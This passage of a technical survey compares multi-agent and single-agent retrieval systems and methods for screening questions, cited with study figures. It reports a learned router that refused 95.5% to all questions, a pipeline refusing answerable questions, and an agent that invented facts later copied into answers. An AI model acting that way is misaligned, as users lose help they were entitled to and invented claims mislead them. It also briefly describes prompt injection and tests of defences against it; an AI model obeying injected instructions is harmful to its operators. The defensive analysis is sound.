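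Parallel work suits questions with independent parts, such as the date and the fee in the graduation question. For questions whose parts depend on each other, *PANINI-DR* (2026) keeps a shared workspace. Once one worker has identified a president's wife, the next worker's question changes from "When was [wife] born?" to "When was Rosalynn Carter born?" A wrong name would make the next worker research the wrong person, so the system checks each finding before recording it and does more research if the check fails.

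Workers also lose information when they summarise. Hirsch and colleagues traced errors in reports on 20 research tasks, using GPT-5 mini to compare each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received. In AI-Q, a system from NVIDIA, 71% of the sampled sentences in the researcher agents' notes had an unsupported claim or a citation fault. Extracts copied from single documents had a problem in only 4% of cases. The researcher agents ran on a small model, which probably explains part of the difference.

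Nevertheless, the tracing attributed 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the supervisor, and most of these were citation faults. The method probably exaggerates this share. It works backwards from the report and stops at the first mistake it finds, so if a researcher invents a claim and the supervisor then drops its citation, the method attributes the error to the supervisor. The automatic judge also agreed with human labels on only 76% of 50 sentences.

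Hirsch and colleagues then gave AI-Q's supervisor the original extracts instead of the researchers' notes. Across 50 tasks, the share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. The improvement is uncertain because each figure has a standard error of about four points, but the change is simple and did not noticeably reduce report quality.

The main drawback of a supervisor is the number of tokens it uses. Anthropic estimates that, compared with an ordinary chat, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many. The extra tokens are hard to justify for a two-part question about one university's rules.

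### Several agents that filter or choose

Several agents can also work on the same question, with a later step selecting from their results. In *MAIN-RAG* (2025), one agent answers the question from each passage separately, a second scores the passages and removes the irrelevant ones, and a third answers from those that remain. The cut-off score for removing passages adapts to the passages retrieved for each question. If the second agent removes a passage needed for the answer, the third cannot recover it.

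*Speculative RAG* (2024) selects among drafts instead. It groups similar documents and makes several varied subsets, each with one document from every group. A small model writes a draft and a rationale from each subset in parallel, and a larger model picks the draft with the highest confidence score. The larger model saves time by judging the rationales without reading all the documents, but it may not be able to tell if a rationale misquotes a document.

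A vote can also decide whether the system answers at all. Iannelli, Kuchipudi and Dvorak (2024), in *SLA Management in Reconfigurable Multi-Agent RAG*, ran up to five GPT-4 agents on each question. Their system answers if at least k of the n agents attempt an answer, where

k = ⌊T × n⌋

T is a threshold between 0 and 1, and the brackets mean rounding down. A scoring model then chooses among the answers. The paper describes T = 0.5 as requiring at least half of the agents, but by this formula two of five are enough, as is one of three. A designer who wants the vote to prevent weak answers should round up.

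This vote counts only how many agents answered, not whether their answers agree. Five agents that read last year's calendar would all vote to answer and could all give the same wrong date. The agents in the experiment used the same model and search system and differed only in how they shortened or reordered the results, so they probably made many of the same errors. With five agents, 22% of the answers lacked support in the retrieved text, compared with 23.5% for the most accurate single agent.

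### Why designers separate the roles

The most common reason for dividing the work is to give each model call a narrower task. Anthropic recommends a sequence of calls when a task divides cleanly into fixed parts, because each call becomes easier, although the user waits longer. Rurański, Nowak and colleagues (2025) found that early models lost track of their instructions when given long technical manuals, a problem they call "task overload" in *How to moderate LLM based chats from hallucinations?*. They therefore used separate prompts for handling the conversation, reviewing documents and writing the answer. This reason matters somewhat less as models become better at handling long prompts.

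Separate roles also allow separate permissions. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a programming system whose exploring agent can read files but not change them. In the design by Iannelli and colleagues, an agent that runs on another company's model receives no sensitive documents. Unlike an instruction in a prompt, software can enforce such limits whatever the model writes. But a limit on document access fails if an agent that can read the sensitive documents passes on their contents in its output, so the designer has to control the messages between agents as well as the agents' tools.

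A third benefit is a record of each step. Carolina Guide logs every intermediate decision and output, so a developer investigating a wrong drop date can see whether the Retriever missed the calendar or the Draft Answerer misread it. A search loop can keep a similar record of its tool calls, and Anthropic needed one to learn why its agents were missing obvious information. But a log is easier to review when the roles are separate, because the developer can judge each entry against a single task.

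Finally, designers want to replace one part without rebuilding the others. In *AOrchestra* (2026), the supervisor defines each worker by its instructions, context, tools and model, and does not depend on how the worker works internally. Designers still need to run new tests after replacing a part. Rurański and colleagues tried many models in the same pipeline, with 20 questions in each of two settings, but they had tuned the prompts for Google's Gemini models and expected other models to need their own. The same difficulty arises with Carolina Guide, because Torkian and Zhou describe a system that answers with GPT-4 Turbo but ran their experiments with GPT-4o mini.

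## Whether dividing the work improves the answers

Narrower tasks, separate permissions and clearer logs do not guarantee better answers. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that a single model should do at least as well as a team of agents if it can read the same material and do the same amount of reasoning. They attribute many of the gains reported for multi-agent systems to extra computation. Their April 2026 paper offers a mathematical argument and experiments.

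### The argument from lost information

Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context available to a single agent (including its own earlier reasoning), and M the messages that agents pass to one another. The argument has four steps:

1. The agents produce M from C, perhaps with some randomness. Whatever M reveals about Y therefore comes from C.
2. By the data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M). Here I(Y; C) is the amount by which knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y, and I(Y; M) is the same quantity for M.
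3. The lowest error rate that anyone could reach from C is no higher than the lowest rate from M. Someone who has C could always write M and then answer just as a reader of M would.
4. The single agent makes full use of C, so it does at least as well as agents that rely on M.

The theorem means that rewriting a text cannot make it more informative about the world. Suppose one agent summarises the academic calendar and another uses the summary to answer a question about the drop deadline. The summary may keep the deadline, make it vague or leave it out. At best, the second agent learns as much about the deadline as it would have from the calendar.

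The second and third steps are mathematically sound, so any objection has to concern the first or the fourth. Tran and Kiela acknowledge that the fourth fails when a model uses a long context poorly. By their theorem, C is at least as good as both M and C̃, the context that the model can effectively use, but the theorem does not establish whether C̃ is better than M. If an agent overlooks the drop deadline in a 200-page handbook, a one-line message from an agent that found it will help, even though the deadline is also in the handbook. Bennani's results with a small Mistral model suggest that this can happen beyond about 2,500 tokens.

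The fourth step also assumes that the agent can work out anything its context implies. The total of a list of fees adds no information to the list, but a model that is bad at sums may answer better if another agent has already done the addition.

The first step fails when agents run their own searches. In Anthropic's research system, the workers read documents that the lead agent never sees, so their messages can contain facts missing from the lead agent's context. The argument still holds if C includes everything the workers read, but then the single agent must fit all of it in its context. A single agent that condenses its own work, as Microsoft's AgenticRAG does in long searches, also answers partly from a summary.

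The argument applies most directly to systems in which a message replaces its source. An agent that receives the original passages along with the message loses no information. Hirsch and colleagues saw a small, uncertain gain when AI-Q's supervisor worked from original extracts, as one would expect from the theorem.

### Equal budgets for reasoning

Tran and Kiela gave every system the same budget of thinking tokens to separate the effect of the design from the effect of extra computation. Thinking tokens are those a model uses for intermediate reasoning, excluding the prompt and the final answer. The budgets ranged from 100 to 10,000 tokens. The models were Qwen3 30B, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue, two test sets in which each answer depends on several linked facts.

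The single agent spent its whole budget in one call, while the multi-agent designs divided theirs:

- In the sequence, a planner splits the question into steps, a separate agent handles each step, and a final agent combines the results.
- With parallel subtasks, the agents work on independent parts at the same time.
- With parallel roles, two agents try to solve the question, one extracts facts and one looks for pitfalls.
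- In the debate, two agents answer and criticise each other, and a judge picks an answer.
- In the ensemble, several agents answer independently, and a judge picks the best answer.

The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across the four models and two test sets.

| Design | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0 | 41.8 | 42.6 |
| Sequence | 36.4 | 37.9 | 38.7 |
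| Parallel subtasks | 32.2 | 36.9 | 39.9 |
| Parallel roles | 36.3 | 38.1 | 42.3 |
| Debate | 37.0 | 38.8 | 42.0 |
| Ensemble | 28.0 | 33.3 | 42.0 |

With 1,000 tokens, the single agent leads the best multi-agent design by three points. With 10,000, it is about level with three of the five multi-agent designs. But with 100 tokens, four of the five beat the single agent, and debate leads it by eight points.

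Tran and Kiela give little weight to the result at 100 tokens because that is too few for useful reasoning. Their detailed figures suggest another reason to doubt it. Gemini 2.5 Pro often exceeded the budget when several agents shared 100 tokens, because Google's interface treats the requested budget as a guide. By Google's count, the single agent used about 84 tokens and the debate used more than 300. At this budget, the single agent answered 37% of FRAMES questions correctly and the debate answered 65%. Gemini 2.5 Pro accounts for about 60% of the debate's average lead. On the two open models, which kept to the limit, the debate led by only about two points.

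At the larger budgets, the single agent often stopped well before the limit. With a limit of 10,000 tokens on FRAMES, Qwen3 used about 1,300 as a single agent and about 4,100 in the debate, yet the single agent was slightly more accurate. The multi-agent designs could therefore do more reasoning under the same limit, but on average they were not more accurate.

Debate using Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue was an exception. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, it answered 47% of questions correctly, compared with 42% for the single agent, but it used three times as many thinking tokens. Tran and Kiela also tried a prompt that told the single agent to weigh several interpretations before answering, which raised its score to 45.5% and closed most of the gap.

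A newer model did not change the overall result. With no limit on reasoning, a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro answered 49.1% of the MuSiQue questions correctly as a single agent and 48.9% in a sequence of agents. Tran and Kiela did not run the other designs in this test.

The single agent and the sequence often fail on different questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, both answered 265 of 1,175 MuSiQue questions correctly, while only the single agent was right on 124 and only the sequence on 72. The sequence considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes led it to an answer that the single agent never considered and sometimes led it away from the question. In 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the correct answer appeared in the sequence's reasoning but not in its final answer. The same happened to the single agent in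 nine of the 72 questions that only the sequence got right, so this kind of mistake can occur without a handoff between agents.

In all of these experiments, the prompts contained only the question, with no retrieved documents. The results are good evidence about reasoning, but little evidence of how well a system would find one clause in hundreds of pages.

Tran and Kiela tested poor use of context by damaging the reasoning that Qwen3 wrote before answering. When they replaced 30% of that text with random tokens, the single agent still led, scoring 24.3% against 21.7% for the sequence. When they replaced 70%, the sequence led with 22.5% against 20.0%. The single agent stayed ahead when they instead added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, which is closer to what a poor search returns. The order can therefore reverse, but text that is 70% random is too unlike a long document to show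 when this would happen in a RAG system.

### Five stages and their simpler rivals

MARO, a system that Khoeurn and colleagues described in November 2026, retrieves from 245 Korean policy reports. They traced one question through the system's five stages: what share of the vehicles registered in Chungbuk province in 2020 were trucks, and what share of the fine dust from road traffic came from trucks? No single report has both figures.

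| Stage | What it does | What it did with the truck question |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Classifies the question and splits comparisons into two searches | Wrote one search for each share |
| Retriever | Runs up to four searches at once and drafts an answer from each | Found 18.3% in a transport plan and 77.0% in a fine-dust strategy |
| Selector | Scores the drafts from 0 to 10 and keeps the best if it reaches 7.5, otherwise the top two | Scored the drafts 8.5 and 9.5 and kept only the second |
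| Synthesizer | Writes a cited answer from the chosen draft and the passages behind all the drafts | Combined the two figures |
| Verifier | Compares each claim with the passages and records a verdict | Found all three claims supported |

The Selector kept a draft that answered only half of the question. The Synthesizer could still give both figures because it also received the passages behind the rejected draft. With only the chosen draft, it would have lost the first figure, the kind of loss that Tran and Kiela's argument describes. In the third of three runs, the system's answer to the same question scored zero for correctness.

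Khoeurn and colleagues compared MARO with a basic pipeline that retrieves eight passages by embedding search and answers in one call. A judge model scored the answers both systems produced using Qwen3 14B, giving each answer 0 to 2 for completeness and 0 to 2 for correctness. On the 90 answerable questions, MARO's answers scored 0.226 higher for completeness, with a 95% interval from 0.115 to 0.344.

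MARO showed no reliable gain in correctness. Over all 100 questions, its average lead was 0.060, with an interval from −0.080 to 0.200, and the lead disappeared when the judge saw the answers without the systems' intermediate steps. With a different model, EXAONE 4.0 32B, MARO scored 0.118 below the basic pipeline, although that interval also included zero. Six human reviewers who rated one run found MARO's answers more complete, but not reliably more correct. They also found that MARO matched figures to the right years more often, but that the basic pipeline's answers were easier to read.

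These gains in completeness do not seem to require five stages. Khoeurn and colleagues built two simpler versions that search once, draft an answer and rewrite it with citations. Neither has a planner, selector or verifier. Both versions scored 0.222 to 0.233 higher on completeness than the basic pipeline, about the same gain as the full system's.

The full system also made at least 3.4 times as many model calls as the basic pipeline, and the true figure is higher because the log omitted the calls that wrote the first drafts. With those included, MARO made about 495 calls per 100 questions in the first run, compared with 100 for the basic pipeline and about 200 for each simpler version.

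The basic pipeline retrieved slightly more of the evidence that the question writers had marked as relevant, so better search does not explain why MARO's answers were more complete. One cause was that the basic pipeline refused questions it could have answered. Khoeurn and colleagues examined 20 answers in which MARO had been more complete. In ten of them, MARO used marked evidence that the basic pipeline had left out, and in five of those ten the basic pipeline had refused to answer. A less strict instruction about refusing might therefore recover part of the gain without adding agents.

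The fuller answers also made more claims that could be wrong. Fourteen of the 20 contained at least one claim that contradicted a retrieved passage, had no source in the passages, or appeared only in an intermediate draft. When asked about cement plants in one county, MARO named two that appear in none of the retrieved passages. The Retriever had invented them in its draft, and the Synthesizer copied them into the answer. An agent's message can therefore add false information as well as lose true information. The basic pipeline cannot copy an error this way because it has no intermediate draft.

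MARO and the basic pipeline also differ in their search methods and prompts, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of dividing the work. The simpler versions give a fairer test, and their results suggest that a designer should try one search, a draft and a rewrite before adding more agents.

### A free agent against a fixed pipeline

Ferrazzi and colleagues tested whether a model that chooses its own steps does better than a fixed sequence. The results show which steps benefit from a model's judgement, but they do not measure the effect of several agents, because the agentic system had one agent with one search tool.

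One such step is rewriting the question before the search. The fixed pipeline always had GPT-4o write a short passage that might answer the question, then searched for text similar to that passage. The agent could decide whether and how to rewrite. The table gives the ranking score (nDCG@10, out of 100) for the documents each system found.

| Questions | No rewriting | Fixed rewriting | Agent decides |
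|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 45.3 | 43.5 | 43.2 |
| General knowledge | 43.7 | 43.9 | 51.7 |
| Claims to verify | 66.2 | 81.1 | 83.1 |
| Grammar forum | 45.8 | 42.8 | 44.3 |
| Average | 50.3 | 52.8 | 55.6 |

The agent had the best average, mainly because of its result on general-knowledge questions. The original wording worked best on finance and grammar. Rewriting helped most with claims, which look least like ordinary questions. A student's question about drop deadlines already resembles the text of the calendar, so a university assistant may gain little from either kind of rewriting.

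The fixed pipeline was better at ranking the retrieved documents. With rewriting and a reranker, it scored 49.5 on average for finance and grammar, while the agent scored 43.9. The agent could improve its results only by searching again, which it did for about 10% of questions, and on average 53% of the documents stayed the same. But Ferrazzi and colleagues gave the agent no reranker, so this test mostly shows that repeated searching is a poor substitute for reranking. They suggest adding a reranker to agentic systems.

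Answer quality also gave little reason to prefer the agent. On the finance questions, a judge model accepted 58% of the agent's answers and 51% of the fixed pipeline's when both used Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model. With the three larger Qwen3 models, the fixed pipeline led by about three to four points, including 95.5% to 91.8% with the largest, which has 32 billion parameters.

The agent used more input tokens than the fixed pipeline because it had to process its instructions and earlier results again at each step. On average across five models, it used 2.7 times as many on finance questions and 3.6 times as many on grammar questions. It also took about one and a half times as long. These figures come from runs of at most three steps, and longer runs would use more tokens.

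Suresh and colleagues found much larger gains from their search loop at Microsoft, but their agent had more tools and harder questions. An agent probably benefits most from choosing its next step when the first search often fails and it has more than one way to continue.

### Separate roles for audit and control

*A Multi-Agent LLM Assistant for IAM* (Moshfegh, 2026), a master's thesis written with the reinsurer Munich Re, reports that dividing the work improved accuracy. The assistant answers questions about identity and access management (IAM), the rules that determine which employees may use which systems. On 100 questions with Llama 3 70B, a system of five agents answered 82% correctly, compared with 76% for a single agent, but the average response time rose from 2.3 to 5.6 seconds.

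The evidence for this gain is weak. The two raters knew which version had written each answer, and one of them was Moshfegh. The five-agent version also retrieved slightly better passages. Moshfegh attributes the improvement mainly to one agent that checked every draft and sent 12 back for another attempt. A single agent followed by the same check might have done as well, but Moshfegh did not test that combination.

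Moshfegh also defends separate roles for reasons other than accuracy. They make errors easier to trace and can help regulators see how the system reached its answer. They also allow an independent check, whereas safety rules that exist only in the prompt are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts text telling the model to ignore its instructions.

These are good reasons to want records and checks, but not all records and checks require several answering agents. A fair test compares multiple agents with a single answering agent that has external checks. In that setup, ordinary software controls which documents the agent can search and logs its actions, and a separate model call examines its draft.

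| Benefit | Would a single agent with external checks have it? |
|---|---|
| Limits on which documents each user can reach | Yes, through a filter in the search software |
| An independent check of rules and claims | Yes, through a separate call that reads the draft |
| A record of searches, passages and drafts | Yes, through a log of every tool call and output |
| A record of the choices between search and answer | Partly, because some choices occur inside a model call |
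| Different access to information for different steps | No, because one agent's context holds everything it has read |

Moshfegh's own system enforces access limits in software, without relying on its agents. It labels each document as general or internal and removes internal documents from the search results of users who are not allowed to see them. The system passed all 110 tests of these rules. A single agent using the same search would have the same protection, because it could not reveal a document it never received.

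An independent check requires only one extra role. In Moshfegh's test of 120 prompt injections, an input filter and prompt design stopped 72, and the checking agent stopped another 35. This supports separating the agent that checks from the agent that answers, but not dividing the answering among a planner, a selector and a writer.

MARO saves the output of every stage, so Khoeurn and colleagues could trace the invented cement plants to the Retriever's draft. The records also showed that both searches for the truck question had left out the year 2020, although each still found the right figure. A single agent's log would also show a badly worded search.

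In the standard version of MARO, the Verifier records its verdict but does not change the answer. Two other versions can replace an answer that fails the check with a refusal. In the first run, the Verifier accounted for about 56% of MARO's recorded prompt tokens and changed no answers. An operator who wants the check only for audits could run it on a sample of answers, using a fraction of the tokens.

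Dividing the work has a clearer advantage in recording intermediate choices. MARO's Selector, for example, writes down a score and a reason for each draft, while a single agent may reject a possible answer without recording it. A single agent's visible reasoning can be quite incomplete. When Tran and Kiela gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a budget of 10,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Google's interface reported an average of 1,687 thinking tokens, but the visible text was only about 359 tokens long. Separate agents reduce this problem but don't solve it, because each one also reasons out of view within its own call, and the reason it writes down may not be the real cause of its choice.

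Only the last benefit in the table strictly requires separate agents. Suppose a student asks the university's assistant, "Can I still drop this course?" The answer depends on the student's record, but the university forbids sending student records to the outside company whose model writes the answers. An agent on the university's own computers could read the record and pass on only that the student is taking a half-term course. In this case, the purpose of dividing the work is to withhold the rest of the record.

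## Screening the question before retrieval

A system can check the question alone and refuse it before searching or writing anything. The four main ways to check it are fixed rules, similarity to labelled examples, a trained classifier, and a language model given the operator's written policy.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule blocks any question that contains certain words or patterns. It runs almost instantly, gives the same result every time, and leaves no doubt about why it blocked a question. Rules work well for text with a fixed form, such as a student number that the university doesn't want to send to an outside company, but they work badly when the decision depends on what the question means. A rule that blocks questions containing both "electives" and "should I" catches "Which electives should I take next term?" but misses "What would you pick for next term?" It also blocks "Should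 I list my electives on the graduation form?", which is a question about procedure.

### Similarity to labelled examples

Ferrazzi and colleagues tested an enhanced pipeline with a router that compares each new question with two sets of example questions, labelled valid and invalid. The router finds the 20 examples with the highest cosine similarity to the question and averages the similarities for each label. It returns the label with the higher average if that average passes a threshold. Otherwise it returns no label, and the operator chooses what happens next.

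Suppose that the invented university's router uses five examples instead of 20. For the electives question, it finds these:

| Example | Label | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "Which classes should I choose for spring?" | Forbidden | 0.82 |
| "Which electives are open next term?" | Permitted | 0.76 |
| "What is the easiest elective?" | Forbidden | 0.72 |
| "Is statistics a good course for me?" | Forbidden | 0.71 |
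| "How many electives do I need?" | Permitted | 0.64 |

The forbidden examples average (0.82 + 0.72 + 0.71) / 3 = 0.75, and the permitted ones average (0.76 + 0.64) / 2 = 0.70. With a threshold of 0.70, the router refuses the question. If it used only the four closest examples, it would drop a permitted one (0.64), yet the permitted average would rise to 0.76 and the question would go through. An operator should therefore test the number of examples as well as the threshold.

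To see the effect of the threshold, suppose the router refuses a question when the forbidden average is the higher of the two and reaches the threshold, and sends every other question to the search.

| Question | Correct response | Forbidden average | Permitted average | Threshold 0.60 | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which electives should I take next term?" | Refuse | 0.75 | 0.70 | Refuses | Refuses | Searches |
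| "What do most history students take next term?" | Refuse | 0.64 | 0.58 | Refuses | Searches | Searches |
| "Which electives count towards a history degree?" | Search | 0.68 | 0.66 | Refuses | Searches | Searches |
| "What is the last day to drop a course?" | Search | 0.41 | 0.79 | Searches | Searches | Searches |

At a threshold of 0.60, the router catches both forbidden questions but wrongly refuses the permitted one about the history degree. At 0.70 it makes no false refusals but misses one forbidden question, and at 0.80 it misses both. No threshold gets all four questions right, because the history degree question is closer to the forbidden examples than the disguised request for advice is. Adding more permitted examples about degree rules would probably help more than adjusting the threshold further.

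The passport question resembles neither set, so it gets no label. If the router sends unlabelled questions to the search, the passport question won't be screened out. If the router refuses them, it will also refuse valid questions that students phrase in unexpected ways, and a higher threshold will then cause more false refusals instead of fewer.

A threshold can also stop working when the underlying model changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tested this with probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. After a model update, the probes still ranked prompts almost as well as before, but the share of harmless prompts they flagged at the old threshold rose from 1% to 15% in the worst case. In the first phase of tests, resetting the threshold on harmless prompts restored the intended rate without any new labels.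 Similarity routers work differently, but an operator who changes the embedding model should expect all the similarities to shift and choose a new threshold.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns a boundary from labelled questions, so it doesn't need to look up examples for each new question. Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, built classifiers to recognise questions outside a collection's subject. They found the main directions in which the documents' vectors differ, then trained standard classifiers on each question's position along them. For a collection on COVID-19 vaccines, one type of classifier was about 98% accurate when the out-of-scope questions came from other ordinary subjects. Its accuracy fell to about 60% on 201 hand-labelled questions from a real attack in which users of the message board 4chan flooded a vaccine chatbot.

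They also compared a classifier with a prompted GPT-4o on 150 vaccine questions and 150 questions from the attack.

| | Trained classifier | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine questions wrongly rejected | 16 of 150 | 24 of 150 |
| Attack questions missed | 102 of 150 | 61 of 150 |
| Time per question | 26 microseconds | 3.2 seconds |

The classifier's time excludes the embedding, which the search needs anyway. It is fast enough to run on every question, but it missed two-thirds of the attack questions. One likely reason is that it learned what "out of scope" meant from questions written by GPT-4o, which do not resemble those of real attackers. Some of the misses may also have been correct decisions. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues had found that the vaccine documents could answer some of the attack questions, and human and automatic raters both found the answers to the missed questions more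 relevant than those to the rejected ones.

A scope classifier does not enforce an operator's rules. The electives question would probably pass one easily, since a university's documents mention electives often. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues treat permission as a separate matter that needs its own filter.

### A language model that reads the policy

Many ready-made safety models can't serve as that filter for a rule such as "never recommend courses" because they detect only fixed categories of harm. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested several safety models on rules written by operators. Qwen3Guard 8B, a fixed-category model, caught 26% of the violations in one test set and 2% in another. DynaGuard 8B, which reads the operator's rules, caught 73% and 69%, but 38% of its alarms in the first set and 12% in the second were false. The test sets consisted mostly of conversations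 and records of agents' actions, so the rates may differ for single questions.

OpenAI released two models for this task in October 2025. Each labels a text according to a written policy, so an operator can change a rule by editing the policy. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them for nuanced subjects, for developers with few labelled examples, and for cases where speed matters less than the quality of the label. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model labelled 46.3% of texts correctly under every one of several policies, compared with 43.2% for the general-purpose GPT-5 Thinking.

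OpenAI acknowledges that policy-reading models are slow and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform them. For its own moderation, it uses small, fast classifiers to choose which texts a similar model examines. A university could do the same with its similarity router. Questions with a forbidden average below 0.60 would go straight to the search, the router would refuse those above 0.80, and only those in between would need the slower model.

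### A similarity router against an agent

Ferrazzi and colleagues compared their similarity router with an agent that decided for itself whether to search. For each of three subjects, they used 500 questions, half valid and half off-topic. A good system should search when a question is valid and skip the search otherwise.

They measured recall (R), the share of valid questions for which the system searched. Precision (P) is the share of its searches that were for valid questions. The F1 score combines the two:

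F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Questions | Router, recall | Router, F1 | Agent, recall | Agent, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 95.1 | 95.7 | 97.7 | 98.8 |
| Grammar forum | 94.7 | 96.6 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Claims to verify (FEVER) | 84.4 | 87.9 | 49.3 | 64.6 |

The agent did slightly better on finance and grammar without needing any labelled examples. On FEVER, a set of factual claims to check against Wikipedia, it did worse than a system that searches every time, which scores 66.7.

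On FEVER, the agent's recall was 49.3. A system that always searches has a recall of 100, so the agent skipped the search for about half of the valid claims. Its precision works out to about 94%, so it rarely searched for off-topic questions. Ferrazzi and colleagues attribute the low recall to the agent searching when it shouldn't have, but their figures show the opposite.

The agent may have treated well-known facts as safe to judge from memory, although its prompt warned that its knowledge might be outdated. A university assistant that made this mistake could answer the drop-deadline question with another university's date. Requiring a search for every question within the subject would be the remedy. The paper's explanation would instead suggest a stricter scope check, which could make the problem worse.

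The router also did worst on FEVER, for a different reason. Valid grammar questions had an average similarity of 0.449 to one another and 0.276 to the off-topic ones. For FEVER the two figures were 0.289 and 0.225, a much smaller gap for the router to use in telling valid questions from off-topic ones.

These results apply to questions like the passport one. GPT-4o wrote the off-topic questions under instructions to keep them harmless and unrelated to the subject, so none resembled a forbidden request for course advice. The test also covered only the decision to search, not whether the systems then refused the off-topic questions or answered them from memory.

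### What the wording leaves out

A router can learn that passports are outside its subject, but it is unlikely to learn from a question's wording alone that the documents lack a rule on internships. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, ran into this limit at the Danish national encyclopedia, whose system searches about 240,000 articles. The system had two search methods. One combined keywords and embeddings, while the other used more computation because a language model first wrote a hypothetical answer, which the system then used for the search. Hussain and Nielbo tried to predict from each question which method it needed, using handwritten rules, trained classifiers, a fine-tuned text encoder and a model that predicted quality scores.

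None of the classifiers worked well. The best one sent more than 90% of 5,000 real questions to the slow search, although the fast search found documents for 72% of a sample of 1,000. Hussain and Nielbo therefore ran the faster searches first and moved to a slower one only if those found nothing. Compared with always using the slow search, this raised the average quality score by 0.14 on a five-point scale and cut response time by 32%.

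Their experiment was about choosing a search method, but a check that tries to predict missing evidence faces the same obstacle. They also found that real users typed about five or six words, while questions written by a language model averaged 10 to 20. An operator who tunes a question check on model-written questions should test it on real ones before relying on it.

### Routers that can choose to refuse

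A designer can also make refusal one of a router's ordinary choices, alongside different ways of searching. Nunepalli (2026), in *SLO-Conditioned Action Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave a router five actions. It could retrieve two, five or ten passages and answer strictly from them, retrieve five and answer more freely, or refuse at once. Each action earned a reward:

reward = a × accuracy − b × cost − c × invention + d × refusal

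The refusal term is positive for a correct refusal and negative for a false one. The weights a to d reflect the operator's priorities, and Nunepalli tried one set that favoured quality and another that favoured low cost. The router learned to predict which action would give the highest reward for each question.

With GPT-4.1 nano and the low-cost weights, the router refused 95.5% of 200 test questions and answered only 1.5% correctly. A variant that gave more weight to clear-cut training examples refused every question. A fixed rule that always retrieved two passages answered about 25% correctly. With the quality weights, the router answered 27.5% correctly, five more questions than the fixed rule, and used about 50% more tokens.

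Nunepalli blames the collapse on an objective that made refusal too attractive. That explains only part of it, because refusing everything averaged a reward of −0.38, worse than the fixed rule's −0.03. The training method probably contributed, since the basic router learned which action was best but not by how much. Suppose refusing is better by 0.1 points on six questions and worse by 1 point on the other four. A router that can't tell these questions apart will learn to refuse all ten, because refusal is usually the best action, and will lose 3.4 points. The variant took account of the margin between the best action and the next best, but that margin can be small when two ways of searching do equally well, even if refusing would be much worse.

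An operator can guard against this by limiting the rate of false refusals during training and by comparing the router with a fixed rule on the same reward. The saving may also be smaller than it appears, because the router's inputs include measures computed from search scores. A system that uses these measures has to search first, although Nunepalli describes refusal as a decision made from the question alone.

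### Blocking and parallel checks

If a check calls a language model, the developer has to decide whether the rest of the system should wait for it. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, part of the documentation for its agent software, describes two options. A blocking check finishes before the answering agent starts. A parallel check, the default, runs while the agent is working and halts it if the question fails the check.

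Suppose the check takes half a second and an answer takes three seconds. Students with permitted questions wait 3.5 seconds with a blocking check and three seconds with a parallel one. Both designs can refuse a forbidden question after half a second, but the parallel design will have spent that time searching or writing unnecessarily. If 50 of 1,000 questions are forbidden, the blocking check delays 950 answers by half a second each to avoid half a second of wasted work on each of the other 50.

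The parallel check therefore seems the better choice for an assistant that only reads documents. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends a blocking check when starting the main agent would be too costly or risky. Personal data can create that risk even if the agent changes nothing. If a question contains a student number, a parallel check can stop the answer, but the number may already have reached the company that runs the model.

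In a chain of agents, the checks cover less than a developer might expect:

| Check | Where it runs |
|---|---|
| Input check | Only on the first agent in the chain |
| Output check | Only on the agent that produces the final output |
| Tool check | On every call to the custom tool it is attached to |

Suppose a supervisor receives the graduation question and sends a worker the sub-question "Which electives would let this student finish on time?" The input check passed the student's question but does not examine the sub-question. Adding an input check to the worker would not help, because input checks run only on the first agent in the chain. OpenAI advises developers who need to check every custom tool call to put the check beside the tool, which here is the search. But according to the *Guardrails* page, tool checks do not apply to hosted tools, so the developer would have to write the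 search as a custom tool.

Developers should test a check with both permitted and forbidden questions, because it is easy to reverse the condition. Sample code in *Guardrails* for an agent that should refuse mathematics homework has the condition reversed, so it blocks messages that are not homework. The equivalent sample in *Guardrails and human review* has the correct condition.

### Restricting the search instead of refusing

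Some restrictions apply to documents rather than to questions. Anyone may ask "How does the university decide grade appeals?", but staff may be allowed to read a handbook that students are not. If the system refused to answer students, they would not get the published rules either. It should search only the documents that the person asking is allowed to read.

| Restriction | What it depends on | Example |
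|---|---|---|
| Question check | What the user asks | Refuses a request for course advice |
| User permission | Who is asking | Hides the staff handbook from students |
| Department | Which office's rules apply | Searches only the history department's documents |
| Publication status | Whether staff have published the document | Hides next year's draft calendar |

Torkian and Zhou apply Carolina Guide's filters for department and publication status inside the search, before it ranks the chunks. If the filters ran only after the search had picked the best 20 chunks, most of those could be ones the student may not read, and few would be left after filtering.

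Unlike a question check, a filter does not have to interpret the user's intention, and users can't get around it by rewording the question. Its errors come from wrong labels on documents or users. It can also make the system abstain without the student knowing why, since the search comes back empty whether a rule is hidden or missing. Telling the student that they lack permission would be more informative, but would also reveal that a restricted document exists. Referring the student to an adviser avoids revealing this.

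### Suggesting a better question

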